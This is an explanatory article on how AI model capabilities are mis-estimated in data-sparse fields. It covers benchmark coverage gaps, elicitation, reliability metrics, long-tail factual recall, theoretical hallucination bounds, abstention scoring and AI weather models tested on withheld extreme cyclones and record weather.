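# Capability blind spots of AI models in domains with little public data, and how their limits can be estimated before deployment

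## What a capability blind spot is and why scarce data hides it

A capability blind spot is a kind of task that an AI model performs much better or much worse than its developers or users believe, where no adequate test has revealed the difference. Blind spots are hardest to find in data-sparse domains, which are fields with little public training material, few test questions, or few people able to grade the answers. The usual examples are specialised branches of science, laboratory practice, languages with few speakers, hospital records and classified work. Most of the models in question are large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on huge collections of it. Many now work as agents that run programs, edit files and look things up, often over many steps, before they give a result.

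Suppose a developer wants to offer a new model to rural clinics whose staff write their notes in a language with a few hundred thousand speakers. No test of a model's medical knowledge exists in that language, and writing one would require doctors who speak it and have the time. The developer has the model's scores on medical questions in English, and perhaps on general questions in a larger related language, and must decide from these whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

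Developers can easily ask a model whether it can do a task, but its answer is not enough to establish that it can. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models predict whether they would succeed at tasks. Every model was overconfident. Most could distinguish likely successes from likely failures better than chance, so a developer might use their predictions to rank tasks by risk, but not to estimate their success rate. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, and several of the strongest grew more overconfident as they worked on long tasks.

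### Three kinds of scarcity

The phrase "data-sparse" covers three separate shortages, and a field can suffer from one without the others.

When people call data scarce, they usually mean that there is little training material. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys areas where this is true, including languages such as Amharic and Sepedi, rare diseases, local statutes, the procedural rules of lower courts, and know-how that practitioners seldom write down. Yet a field can have almost no training material and still have excellent tests. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five programming languages whose inventors deliberately made them awkward. It reports 684,596 projects labelled Python, a mainstream language, on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and 11 for Shakespeare,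 whose programs read like the dialogue of a play. Tasks in these languages are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the model learned from, and the project counts help quantify the difference. Grading needs no expert because a computer runs each program on six test cases and compares the output with the correct answer.

Law, by contrast, has plenty of public text but few benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare models. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) sorted the tasks of 43 agent benchmarks by occupation. It estimated that 70% of legal work is digital, but legal tasks made up only 0.3% of the benchmark examples. For management, the figures were 88% and 1.4%. Most of the effort went into computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. The paper attributes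 this to convenience, since programming tasks are easy to state and check. A similar count in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) found that 16 major benchmarks together left out 13 of 55 areas of digital work. For banking, *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) found public benchmarks for only 24 of 41 general work activities, though the missing ones include some that few people would use a language model for, such as operating vehicles.

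In some fields, hardly anyone can judge an answer. Nearly 1,000 researchers wrote the 2,500 specialist questions in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, according to Texas A&M (2026). Its subjects range from ancient Palmyrene inscriptions to the microanatomy of birds (Neuroscience News, *Humanity's Last Exam*). A reader who knows no Palmyrene cannot tell a correct translation from a fluent wrong one. Once experts have written an answer key, the reference answers used to score a benchmark, a clerk or a program can grade every later model. But much professional work has no single right answer. Grading a treatment plan, for example, requires a rubric, which is a list of grading criteria, and a competent person to read each new plan from each new model.

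The clinics' language suffers from all three shortages at once.

### How a test can mislead

Even where a test exists, its score can misrepresent a model's ability. The answer key may contain mistakes, which can go unnoticed for a long time in a field with few experts. In theoretical physics, faulty tests made models look weaker than they were. Benchmark publishers also don't always check the grading. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examined five widely used set-ups for testing agents and could not quantify how well the grading captures the intended ability for any of them. It concludes that a score of 82% on such a benchmark does not mean a model has 82% of that ability.

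Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, raises scores because a model can succeed by recall. Sharma and Chopra cite a comparison in which some models did up to 8% worse on new school mathematics problems than on a well-known public set. *Agents' Last Exam* keeps some of its tasks private and replaces the public ones from time to time. This requires a supply of new questions, which a small field lacks. But obscurity gives some protection. Sharma and Chopra argue that nobody has a commercial reason to train a model on Brainfuck.

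A developer with no test often uses a proxy task, an easier or cheaper task that stands in for the one that matters. English medical questions would be the natural proxy for the clinics. The odd programming languages are proxies too. Companies have in-house languages and configuration files that no public collection contains, and a model's performance on Brainfuck may indicate how well it would perform on those, but that link needs its own evidence.

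### Neither the best nor the worst

Capability is what a model can do when someone prompts and equips it well. Reliability is how often it succeeds when it repeats the same task or tries a similar one. A single good score isn't enough to determine either, because the model might have done better with a different set-up or worse on a second run.

The programming languages show how much a score can understate capability. In March 2026, Sharma and Chopra gave five models 80 short problems in each language. The top models solved all 80 when they could answer in Python or JavaScript, but in the obscure languages the best score was 11.2%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, which is laid out on a two-dimensional grid. Worked examples and eight attempts instead of one hardly helped, which Sharma and Chopra took as evidence of "a real capability ceiling". Three months later, in *Frontier Coding Agents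 Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) ran GPT-5.4 as an agent on four of the five languages. With the ability to edit files, run its code locally any number of times, and submit up to three answers per problem, it averaged 99.7%.

The improvement came partly from a technique that the instructions never mentioned. The agent wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck code, so it could use Python to keep track of details that are nearly impossible to follow in the raw symbols. It solved 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems this way. When Sharma and colleagues forbade the technique, the count fell to 29, still far above the results from March.

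Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. Since nobody can try every set-up, a measured score is at most a lower bound on capability, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its own results that way. *Frontier Lag* (2026) goes further and argues that a finding about what a model can do is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if the study leaves out how the testers equipped the model. More tools do not raise every model's score, though. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had comparable tools in the June experiment and averaged 11.3%.

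The clearest figures for the lower end come from a benchmark that doesn't involve scarce data. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the Google group tested 18 models on them repeatedly.

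| What counts as success | Result for the five best models |
|---|---|
| A right answer on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| At least one success in four | 100% |
| Right every time, across repeated runs and variants | 85.8% on average (80.5% to 92.4%) |

Kelly and colleagues call the upper measure the ceiling and the strict one the floor. For the least consistent of the 18 models, the two differed by 80 percentage points.

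Some of the drop would occur even if errors were random. A model that errs at random on 3% of tries will get four in a row right about 89% of the time, and twenty in a row about 54% of the time. But the errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning also helped much less there than on text, so a user who mostly needs images read would see a higher failure rate than the average. The 86% figure also doesn't measure how reliable these models are on easy questions in general, because a seed question got into the benchmark only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. This filter favours questions that models answer inconsistently.

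Anyone can write and check such questions. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google DeepMind has opened the search to the public, with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that the leading models still fail. Nobody could run that contest for medical notes in the clinics' language. Running a model four times costs little there too, but the same few doctors would have to write four variants of each question and grade every answer.

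In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into consistency, robustness to small changes, predictability of failure, and limits on the damage when something goes wrong. They measure the consistency of outcomes as the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. The value is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if it succeeds at every task in half of its runs. Two agents can therefore both score 50% on a benchmark, one by solving the same half of the tasks every time and the other by solving every task half the time. A clinic could give the first agent the work it can do, once somebody had found out which half that is. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

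### Overrating and underrating

People can overrate or underrate a model. Overrating it means trusting it with work it cannot do, or cannot do often enough. Sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (confident false statements) because the tools looked up documents before answering. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) recounts that an independent evaluation then found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. Hospitals used an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, before outsiders had tested it. The people harmed often never chose to rely on the system.

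The harm from underrating a model is harder to notice. Patients go without a tool that would have helped them, or a company pays for work that a model could have done. Underrating is more dangerous when the ability could be misused. A developer who believes that a model cannot assist with hazardous laboratory work has little reason to restrict it, and after release someone with better tools or more patience may find the ability. Such mistakes can be large. In the Brainfuck results, anyone who took the March figures for a limit was wrong by almost 90 points.

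Overrating a model's ability tends to be discovered through complaints, provided that users can recognise a bad answer, and many cannot in fields where competent graders are rare. Underrating it may go unnoticed, because people do not try a tool on work they think is beyond it.

### From known results to behaviour in use

A developer without a test has to predict what the model would score on one from known results, such as the model's scores in neighbouring subjects or the scores of earlier models. If someone builds the test, the developer can compare the prediction with the measured score, then infer from the measured score how the model will behave in use.

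Predicting a model's score from known results can fail badly when models perform alike on familiar tasks, which is when the prediction looks safest. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of repairs to real Python software, GPT-5.4 scored 78.2% and Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8%, but in the obscure languages they averaged 99.7% and 11.3%. Reynolds traces the difficulty to an old problem about induction posed by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. The same observations fit many general descriptions, which disagree only about cases nobody has examined yet. Success on a set of legal questions may reflect general legal reasoning, skill at answering questions when the relevant text is supplied, or familiarity with that style of question. Testing with more questions of the same style will not show which. Forecasters summarize their misses as a mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and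 measured scores in percentage points, but an average over familiar fields does not guarantee similar accuracy in a new one.

Even with a correct answer key and good elicitation, a measured score is uncertain, especially in small fields, where tests have fewer problems. For a score of 80% on 80 problems, Sharma and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values compatible with the result at that level) of about ten points either way. With 20 problems, the interval would be roughly twice as wide.

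The last step, from testing to use, changes what is being studied. A benchmark covers a model's responses. In a clinic, the things to study are the output of a product built around the model, the notes after a nurse has corrected them, and what happens to the patient. The result that matters there may be uplift, which is how much people's work improves when they have the model. A model can score well on a benchmark and still provide little uplift. For this reason, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats validity as a property of the inference drawn from a score, and calls for stating both the inference and its conditions explicitly.

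Reynolds adds that findings that are sound individually do not always combine into a sound argument. One study may show that a model answers legal questions well when it has the text in front of it, and another that lawyers catch most errors in memos from a research tool. Both can be correct, and both concern "legal work", but the first does not support the second. Combining them requires showing that the system, population, conditions, outcome and period match, or finding separate evidence that accounts for the differences. Different people usually hold different parts of that evidence. The developer of the clinic model knows its English scores and how it was equipped for those tests, while the clinics will see the notes it writes and what the nurses change.

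## Rare facts: how accuracy depends on how often something was written down

A developer who has no test but does have the model's training data can count how often a fact appears in it. The count helps predict accuracy on short factual questions, because models answer more accurately about things that more documents mention. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023, first posted in 2022) measured this relationship. The "long tail" refers to the many facts that each appear only a few times on the web.

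### Counting documents

Kandpal and colleagues used entity linking to count the documents relevant to a question. A program finds the names of people, places and things in text and matches each to an entry in a reference list, so that "Florence" and "City of Florence" count as the same place. For a question about the city where the poet Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

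A document can mention both names without stating the fact. When the team read one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant. Even this crude count tracked accuracy closely. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both names and more than 55% when ten thousand did. Counts of documents that mention only Dante, or only Florence, were less informative, and they did not correlate with accuracy on questions where the two names appeared together fewer than five times.

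People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare things are not harder for some other reason. To test causation, Kandpal and colleagues first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text. They then took 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted all the relevant documents, about 30% of the collection, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many documents. The deletion made little difference on questions with few, since the first model had mostly failed those anyway. The second model also had 30% fewer training steps, but that alone would not easily explain why accuracy fell most on the questions that lost the most documents.

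Larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly, but accuracy improved slowly with size. Extrapolating from the BLOOM models, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. At one byte each, those parameters would fill an exabyte of memory. Collecting more web text also looked unpromising, because facts that were rare in one of the collections they compared were mostly rare in the others.

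Giving the model source text along with the question worked far better. With the right Wikipedia paragraph in the prompt, the GPT-Neo family of open models did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people had. Using an ordinary keyword search to find the paragraph also raised accuracy, most of all for rare facts, although the search was slightly less successful when few documents mentioned the fact.

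The clinics' developer would struggle to use this method to find missing facts. Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question with a count of zero, because a zero usually meant that the linking had failed. In a small language, where the reference list may lack the local names of drugs and illnesses, such failures would be common and would look the same as real absences. Counts of web pages are a rougher measure and cannot show which facts are missing, because they describe a whole language.

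### What newer models remember

Companies rarely publish the training data of their strongest models, so outsiders cannot repeat the count, but they can still test the models on obscure facts. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) put 6,000 questions on 42 topics to models that had no web access or other tools. The questions, which an automated system wrote from authoritative sources, were meant to test facts that only an expert would know. One question, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), asks what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given".

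In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the best accuracy, 39%. A year later, Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, listed Claude Fable 5.1 first with 68%. The questions had changed by then. The new set has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models score lower on it than on the old set, so the real improvement is probably larger than 29 points.

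The BLOOM extrapolation was therefore a poor guide to how much later models would remember. It described the effect of enlarging one kind of model and changing nothing else, but developers also changed the data and the training. Size still matters, since Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate among those whose parameters are public.

Rare facts remain harder to learn because each mention of a fact adjusts the model's parameters only slightly. When a fact has few mentions, the total change is small, and later text can overwrite it. Badhe and colleagues describe this effect and add that a model may retain a fact but still fail to produce it. Models usually choose each word at random from the more likely candidates. Common settings exclude unlikely words, which may include the correct rare name, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

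### Facts that appear once

Counting also supports a prediction about facts that are missing from the training data. The prediction relies on the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net. The estimate is that the next butterfly has a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. This is because a butterfly picked at random from the 100 has exactly a 20% chance of belonging to a species not found among the other 99, and the next catch should be much like it.

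*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applied the idea to language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of new statements from the same sources would concern people whose birthdays are not in the training text. A base model, which has been trained to imitate text but not yet to act as an assistant, will still give a date for these people, because texts of this kind do. It can only guess, so it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. It should therefore get about 20% of the birthdays in the new statements wrong, even if everything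 in the training text was true.

The formal result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training statements whose subject appears only once, *w* is the number of possible wrong answers (the smallest such number, if questions differ), and *N* is the number of training statements. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration on the answers to which the model assigns a probability above 1/*w*. If the model is calibrated in the sense used here, these answers are as common in its output as in the training text, and *δ* is zero. Ordinary pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, pushes *δ* towards zero, because otherwise simply rescaling the model's probabilities would fit the text better.

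With 364 wrong dates and 100 million statements, the second and third terms subtract 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated base model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated algorithm would be wrong at most 20.1% of the time in this example, so the lower bound could not be much higher.

The lower bound on the error rate is much weaker for a small field. With one million statements and the same 20% share, it drops below 8%, and with fewer than about 330,000 statements it disappears. The model may still make many errors, but the theorem no longer rules out a low error rate.

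The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, so no pattern helps predict it. It also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, that the training text contains no errors, and that users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher where the text contains mistakes or states facts in several ways. But if the answers follow a pattern, a model could have a lower error rate than the bound.

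Miao and Kearns tested the prediction in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) by varying the share of "monofacts", facts that appear only once, in simulated training data. Hallucination changed with that share as the theory predicts, according to the summary in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026). A developer who holds the training data could therefore roughly estimate a base model's errors on arbitrary facts before writing any test questions. Miao and Kearns also reduced hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating models, concentrating probability on facts the models had learned well.

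A finished product need not hallucinate at that rate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer from a fixed table, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never make anything up. The bound doesn't apply to such a system because it is badly calibrated in the sense above: it abstains far more often than its training text does. A model with a search tool also doesn't have to guess a birthday if the tool finds a page that gives it, but it must still guess or abstain if nobody ever put the birthday online.

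Developers have had little reason to teach abstention, because most benchmarks give no credit for it. When "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. At a threshold of 90%, a right answer would earn one point and a wrong answer would lose nine.

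### What a test did not sample

The butterfly argument also applies to a model's answers. A test samples only part of what a model knows, and the number of items that appear only once indicates how much has not yet appeared. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) used this to estimate how many mathematical theorems a model can name. The researchers asked each model 30,000 times for 20 theorems, checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, merged duplicates, and counted how often each theorem appeared.

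Let *n*₁ be the number of theorems that appeared once, *n*₂ the number that appeared twice, and so on. If the researchers asked the same number of questions again, the basic estimate of the number of new theorems they would see is *n*₁ − *n*₂ + *n*₃ − …. For *t* times as many questions, the estimate becomes *t* *n*₁ − *t*² *n*₂ + *t*³ *n*₃ − …. Li and colleagues set *t* to 100, which multiplies *n*₂ by 10,000 and *n*₃ by a million, so small chance variations in the counts would cause large errors in the estimate. They therefore used a smoothed version that shrinks the later terms and drops all terms after the first six, eight or ten.

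| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Share already seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3, 70 billion parameters | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| LLaMA 3, 3 billion parameters | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had the higher estimated total because more of the theorems it named were rare. The gap between the number named and the estimated total can be much wider in other subjects. The larger LLaMA model named 1,777 human diseases, and its estimated total was 7,564.

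Li and colleagues checked the method by hiding part of the answers and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but they extrapolated to at most three times the observed data, while the totals in the table extrapolate to a hundred times.

The totals also probably do not measure how much a model knows. Claude 3.7 Sonnet surely knew more than 201 theorems, and more than a LLaMA model with three billion parameters did. Its total was probably low because it kept listing the same famous ones. Clearer instructions and more random sampling also raised the estimates, so each estimate describes what a model would eventually list under one set-up. A model might still correctly answer a direct question about an obscure theorem it would not list.

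The method could still help where test questions are scarce, since it needs only a prompt and a way to check names. But a small field may have no way to check them. Li and colleagues relied on a public catalogue of 11,872 entries to count diseases, and there may be no such catalogue for the illnesses that the clinics' patients describe in their own language.

### Confidence as a warning

If a model could recognise its own gaps, users would need no catalogue. AA-Omniscience tests this by telling models that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and an abstention or a partly correct answer counts as zero. The net score is

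100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

and runs from −100 to 100. Answering pays only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly but gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or about 49% of all questions, for a net score of roughly −10. Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36% correctly but guessed less often, and had the highest score, 4.8. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models knew more but were not consistently better at declining to answer when they didn't know.

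Models have since become much better at this, though unevenly. On the current version of its benchmark, Artificial Analysis ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than any other model listed but scores 46. The published figures imply that Fable gets about 22% of all questions wrong, while Gemini gets about 5% wrong and only about 59% right. A clinic that cannot check the answers might reasonably prefer Gemini.

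The best model also depended on the subject. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A hospital or laboratory that relied on overall scores could therefore choose the wrong model.

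Caution can also lower a model's score. *FinCutBench* (2026) tests when a model's financial knowledge ends. It gave five models 1,800 multiple-choice questions about January to September 2026, with and without the option "I don't know". With the option, every model was more accurate on the questions it answered but less accurate over all questions, when abstentions counted as errors. GPT-6 Astra answered only a small number. For example, a model that answers 10% of questions and gets 80% of those right has an overall accuracy of 8%, far below the 25% expected from random guessing among four choices. It is hard to tell from that score alone whether such a model lacks the knowledge or is merely cautious.

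Many models give a confidence level with their answers, which users can compare across subjects. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models to answer 1,500 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, and to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The measure was the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that every right answer received higher confidence than every wrong one.

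The average score was 0.75 for applied and professional subjects, 0.66 for natural science and 0.655 for formal reasoning. Difficulty does not explain this order, since the models were least accurate in the applied subjects. An overall score can also hide a failure in one area. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 overall and 0.89 in applied subjects, but 0.49 in natural science, which is no better than chance. However, individual models' patterns across subjects were mostly unstable. When Cacioli split the questions in half, a model's pattern in one half barely predicted its pattern in the other.

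The way of asking mattered too. Twenty of the models also took a test in which they chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. How reliable a model's confidence was on that test did not correlate with how reliable it was on MMLU. Good warnings on English medical questions are therefore weak evidence that a model will give good warnings in the clinics' language. The developer can count how often the model abstains in that language without an answer key, but needs doctors who can read the remaining answers to find out how many are wrong.

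### Facts with a pattern

Birthdays are an extreme case because a model can't work them out by reasoning. Much professional knowledge follows patterns that a model can use. A model that has never encountered a drug may infer from a name ending in "-olol" that it is probably a beta blocker, a type of heart medicine. Its error rate on such questions can be well below the share of facts that appear only once in the training data.

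Models also fail for reasons unrelated to rarity. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. Language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and found the one D. Document counts would not have predicted that DeepSeek-V3 would miscount or that reasoning in writing would help.

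In other cases, it is hard to tell whether a model lacks facts or reasons poorly. Badhe and colleagues cite the MIMIC-RD study, in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant signs. Diagnosis requires reasoning, but it also requires knowing which signs indicate a rare disease, and few people have written that down.

Kandpal and colleagues studied only short factual questions and did not establish whether document counts predict performance on other tasks. Document counts may not, since an agent solved nearly all of the Brainfuck problems even though little Brainfuck code is public. Agents have also solved research problems in theoretical physics without web access.

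## Storms and molecules withheld from training

Developers can create a blind spot on purpose by removing a known region of the data, training a model on the rest, and testing it on what they removed. They then know both the right answers and exactly which data the model wasn't trained on. Kandpal and colleagues did this with documents about single facts, which a model can rarely work out from other facts. In weather and chemistry, a model might infer a missing case from related ones, and withholding data tests whether it can.

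### Cyclones without the strong ones

A "gray swan" is a weather event that is physically possible but so rare that the historical record contains no example. Nobody can test a forecast of such an event against observations, so in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) withheld known storms from a model's training data.

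The model, FourCastNet, takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later, then uses that prediction to make the next one. It learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physical model. Tropical cyclones are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower, so the team removed every sample from 1979 to 2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data and nearly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, the top three on the hurricane scale.

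For comparison, they made one training set by removing a random quarter of the data but keeping the strong storms, and two more by removing the strong storms from a single ocean basin each. They trained five models on each reduced set and five on the full data, 25 in all. They tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, a threshold that roughly corresponds to Category 5 in ERA5.

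| Removed from training | Forecasts for Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Storms strengthen about as they should, though somewhat too little |
| A random quarter, keeping strong storms | Much the same |
| Strong storms everywhere | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa, and storms that are already strong weaken |
| Strong storms in the Western Pacific | All tested storms there strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa |
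| Strong storms in the North Atlantic | All tested storms there strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa |

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost all forecasts from the models trained on strong storms had Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa. The models trained without strong storms produced 255 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and in every one Lee first weakened and then stayed above 980 hPa for five days. A forecaster using these forecasts would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm, and could not have detected the error from the spread of the forecasts because they agreed closely.

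Ordinary tests would not have revealed this weakness either. The models trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strongest ones. Cyclone paths depend on large-scale winds, which are not rare. Cyclones also cover only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, according to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026). If a model's error doubled at those points and stayed the same everywhere else, its average error would rise by only half a percent.

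### Why storms from other oceans helped

The training data of the models that failed still included many storms from the middle latitudes with pressures below 988 hPa. But those storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses. Winds also strengthen markedly as pressure falls in the tropics, whereas very low pressure in the middle latitudes often comes with light winds. The mid-latitude storms were therefore poor examples of how a tropical cyclone behaves.

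Training on strong cyclones from another ocean, which follow the same physics, partly made up for the missing ones. A version of FourCastNet trained without the Western Pacific's strong storms did about as well as the full version on three of the 13 storms tested there. Sun and colleagues suggest that it did worse on the others because it was trained on fewer strong storms in total, since about half of the removed cyclones came from that basin.

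In April 2024 a storm dropped 60 mm of rain on the area around Dubai in 12 hours. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, although the rainfall was almost twice the highest in their training data for the area. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) give two possible explanations. A model might extrapolate from weaker storms in the same place, or it might "translocate", applying what it learned from equally strong storms elsewhere. They found many similar storms with as much rain or more in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

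To test the second explanation without training GraphCast from scratch, the researchers capped the rainfall of similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm and trained the finished model a little further on the altered data. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly. This is good evidence that GraphCast applies what it learned from other regions to Dubai, but weaker evidence that it cannot extrapolate. The altered data contained false rainfall values rather than missing ones, so GraphCast in effect learned that such storms never bring much more than 30 mm.

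Similar examples in the training data do not guarantee a good forecast. GraphCast predicted 30 to 60 mm of precipitation for five storms that each brought more than 90 mm, even though its training data included a storm of the same kind with 126 mm. Part of the shortfall occurs because such models blur fine detail, and that part would probably remain even if the training data contained more extreme storms.

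### Record weather and the 2026 hurricane forecasts

FourCastNet is old by the field's standards, and retraining newer models is expensive, so most later studies have instead tested finished models on weather that broke records after their training data ended. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with HRES, the European weather centre ECMWF's main high-resolution physics-based forecast. The AI models were mostly better on average, but HRES was better on heat, cold and wind records at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors also grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

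Two studies from October 2026 dispute that conclusion. The three models each give a single forecast, and their developers trained them to minimise squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 41 °C and tomorrow will be either 38 °C or 42 °C with equal probability. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 40 °C, which is below the record and 2 °C too low whenever the record is broken, however accurately the model represents heat. Zhang and colleagues had tried to allow for the effect of selecting events by their outcome. They also looked at cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. But *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking for temperature records depended on which of two reconstructions of the weather was treated as the truth. HRES was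 more accurate when judged against one, and the AI models were more accurate when judged against the other. For the strength of record winds, HRES was more accurate against both.

Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts, so a rare outcome can appear in some forecasts even if the average is moderate. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) counted how often a heat record in 2022 exceeded every forecast in the set. This happened for 39% to 45% of records with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and for 9% to 17% with Google's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction lowered the ECMWF figure to between 9% and 16%, but WeatherNext 2 still scored better on measures that also count false alarms.

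Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that AI ensembles were better on heat and cold records, with mixed results for wind. However, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage on heat records two days ahead came from cases in which no record occurred, because it raised fewer false alarms. For the most extreme heat they examined, WeatherNext 2's overall score was 61% better than the physics-based ensemble's, but its error was 18% larger on the readings that reached that level. There were only 28 such readings, some probably from the same heatwave, so the 18% figure is very uncertain. A good score on extremes can therefore hide poor forecasts of the extremes that happen, just as a good global score can hide poor forecasts of cyclones.

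This is consistent with the cyclone experiment. A temperature that breaks a record in one town may be common elsewhere, so a model's global training data may include many similar days.

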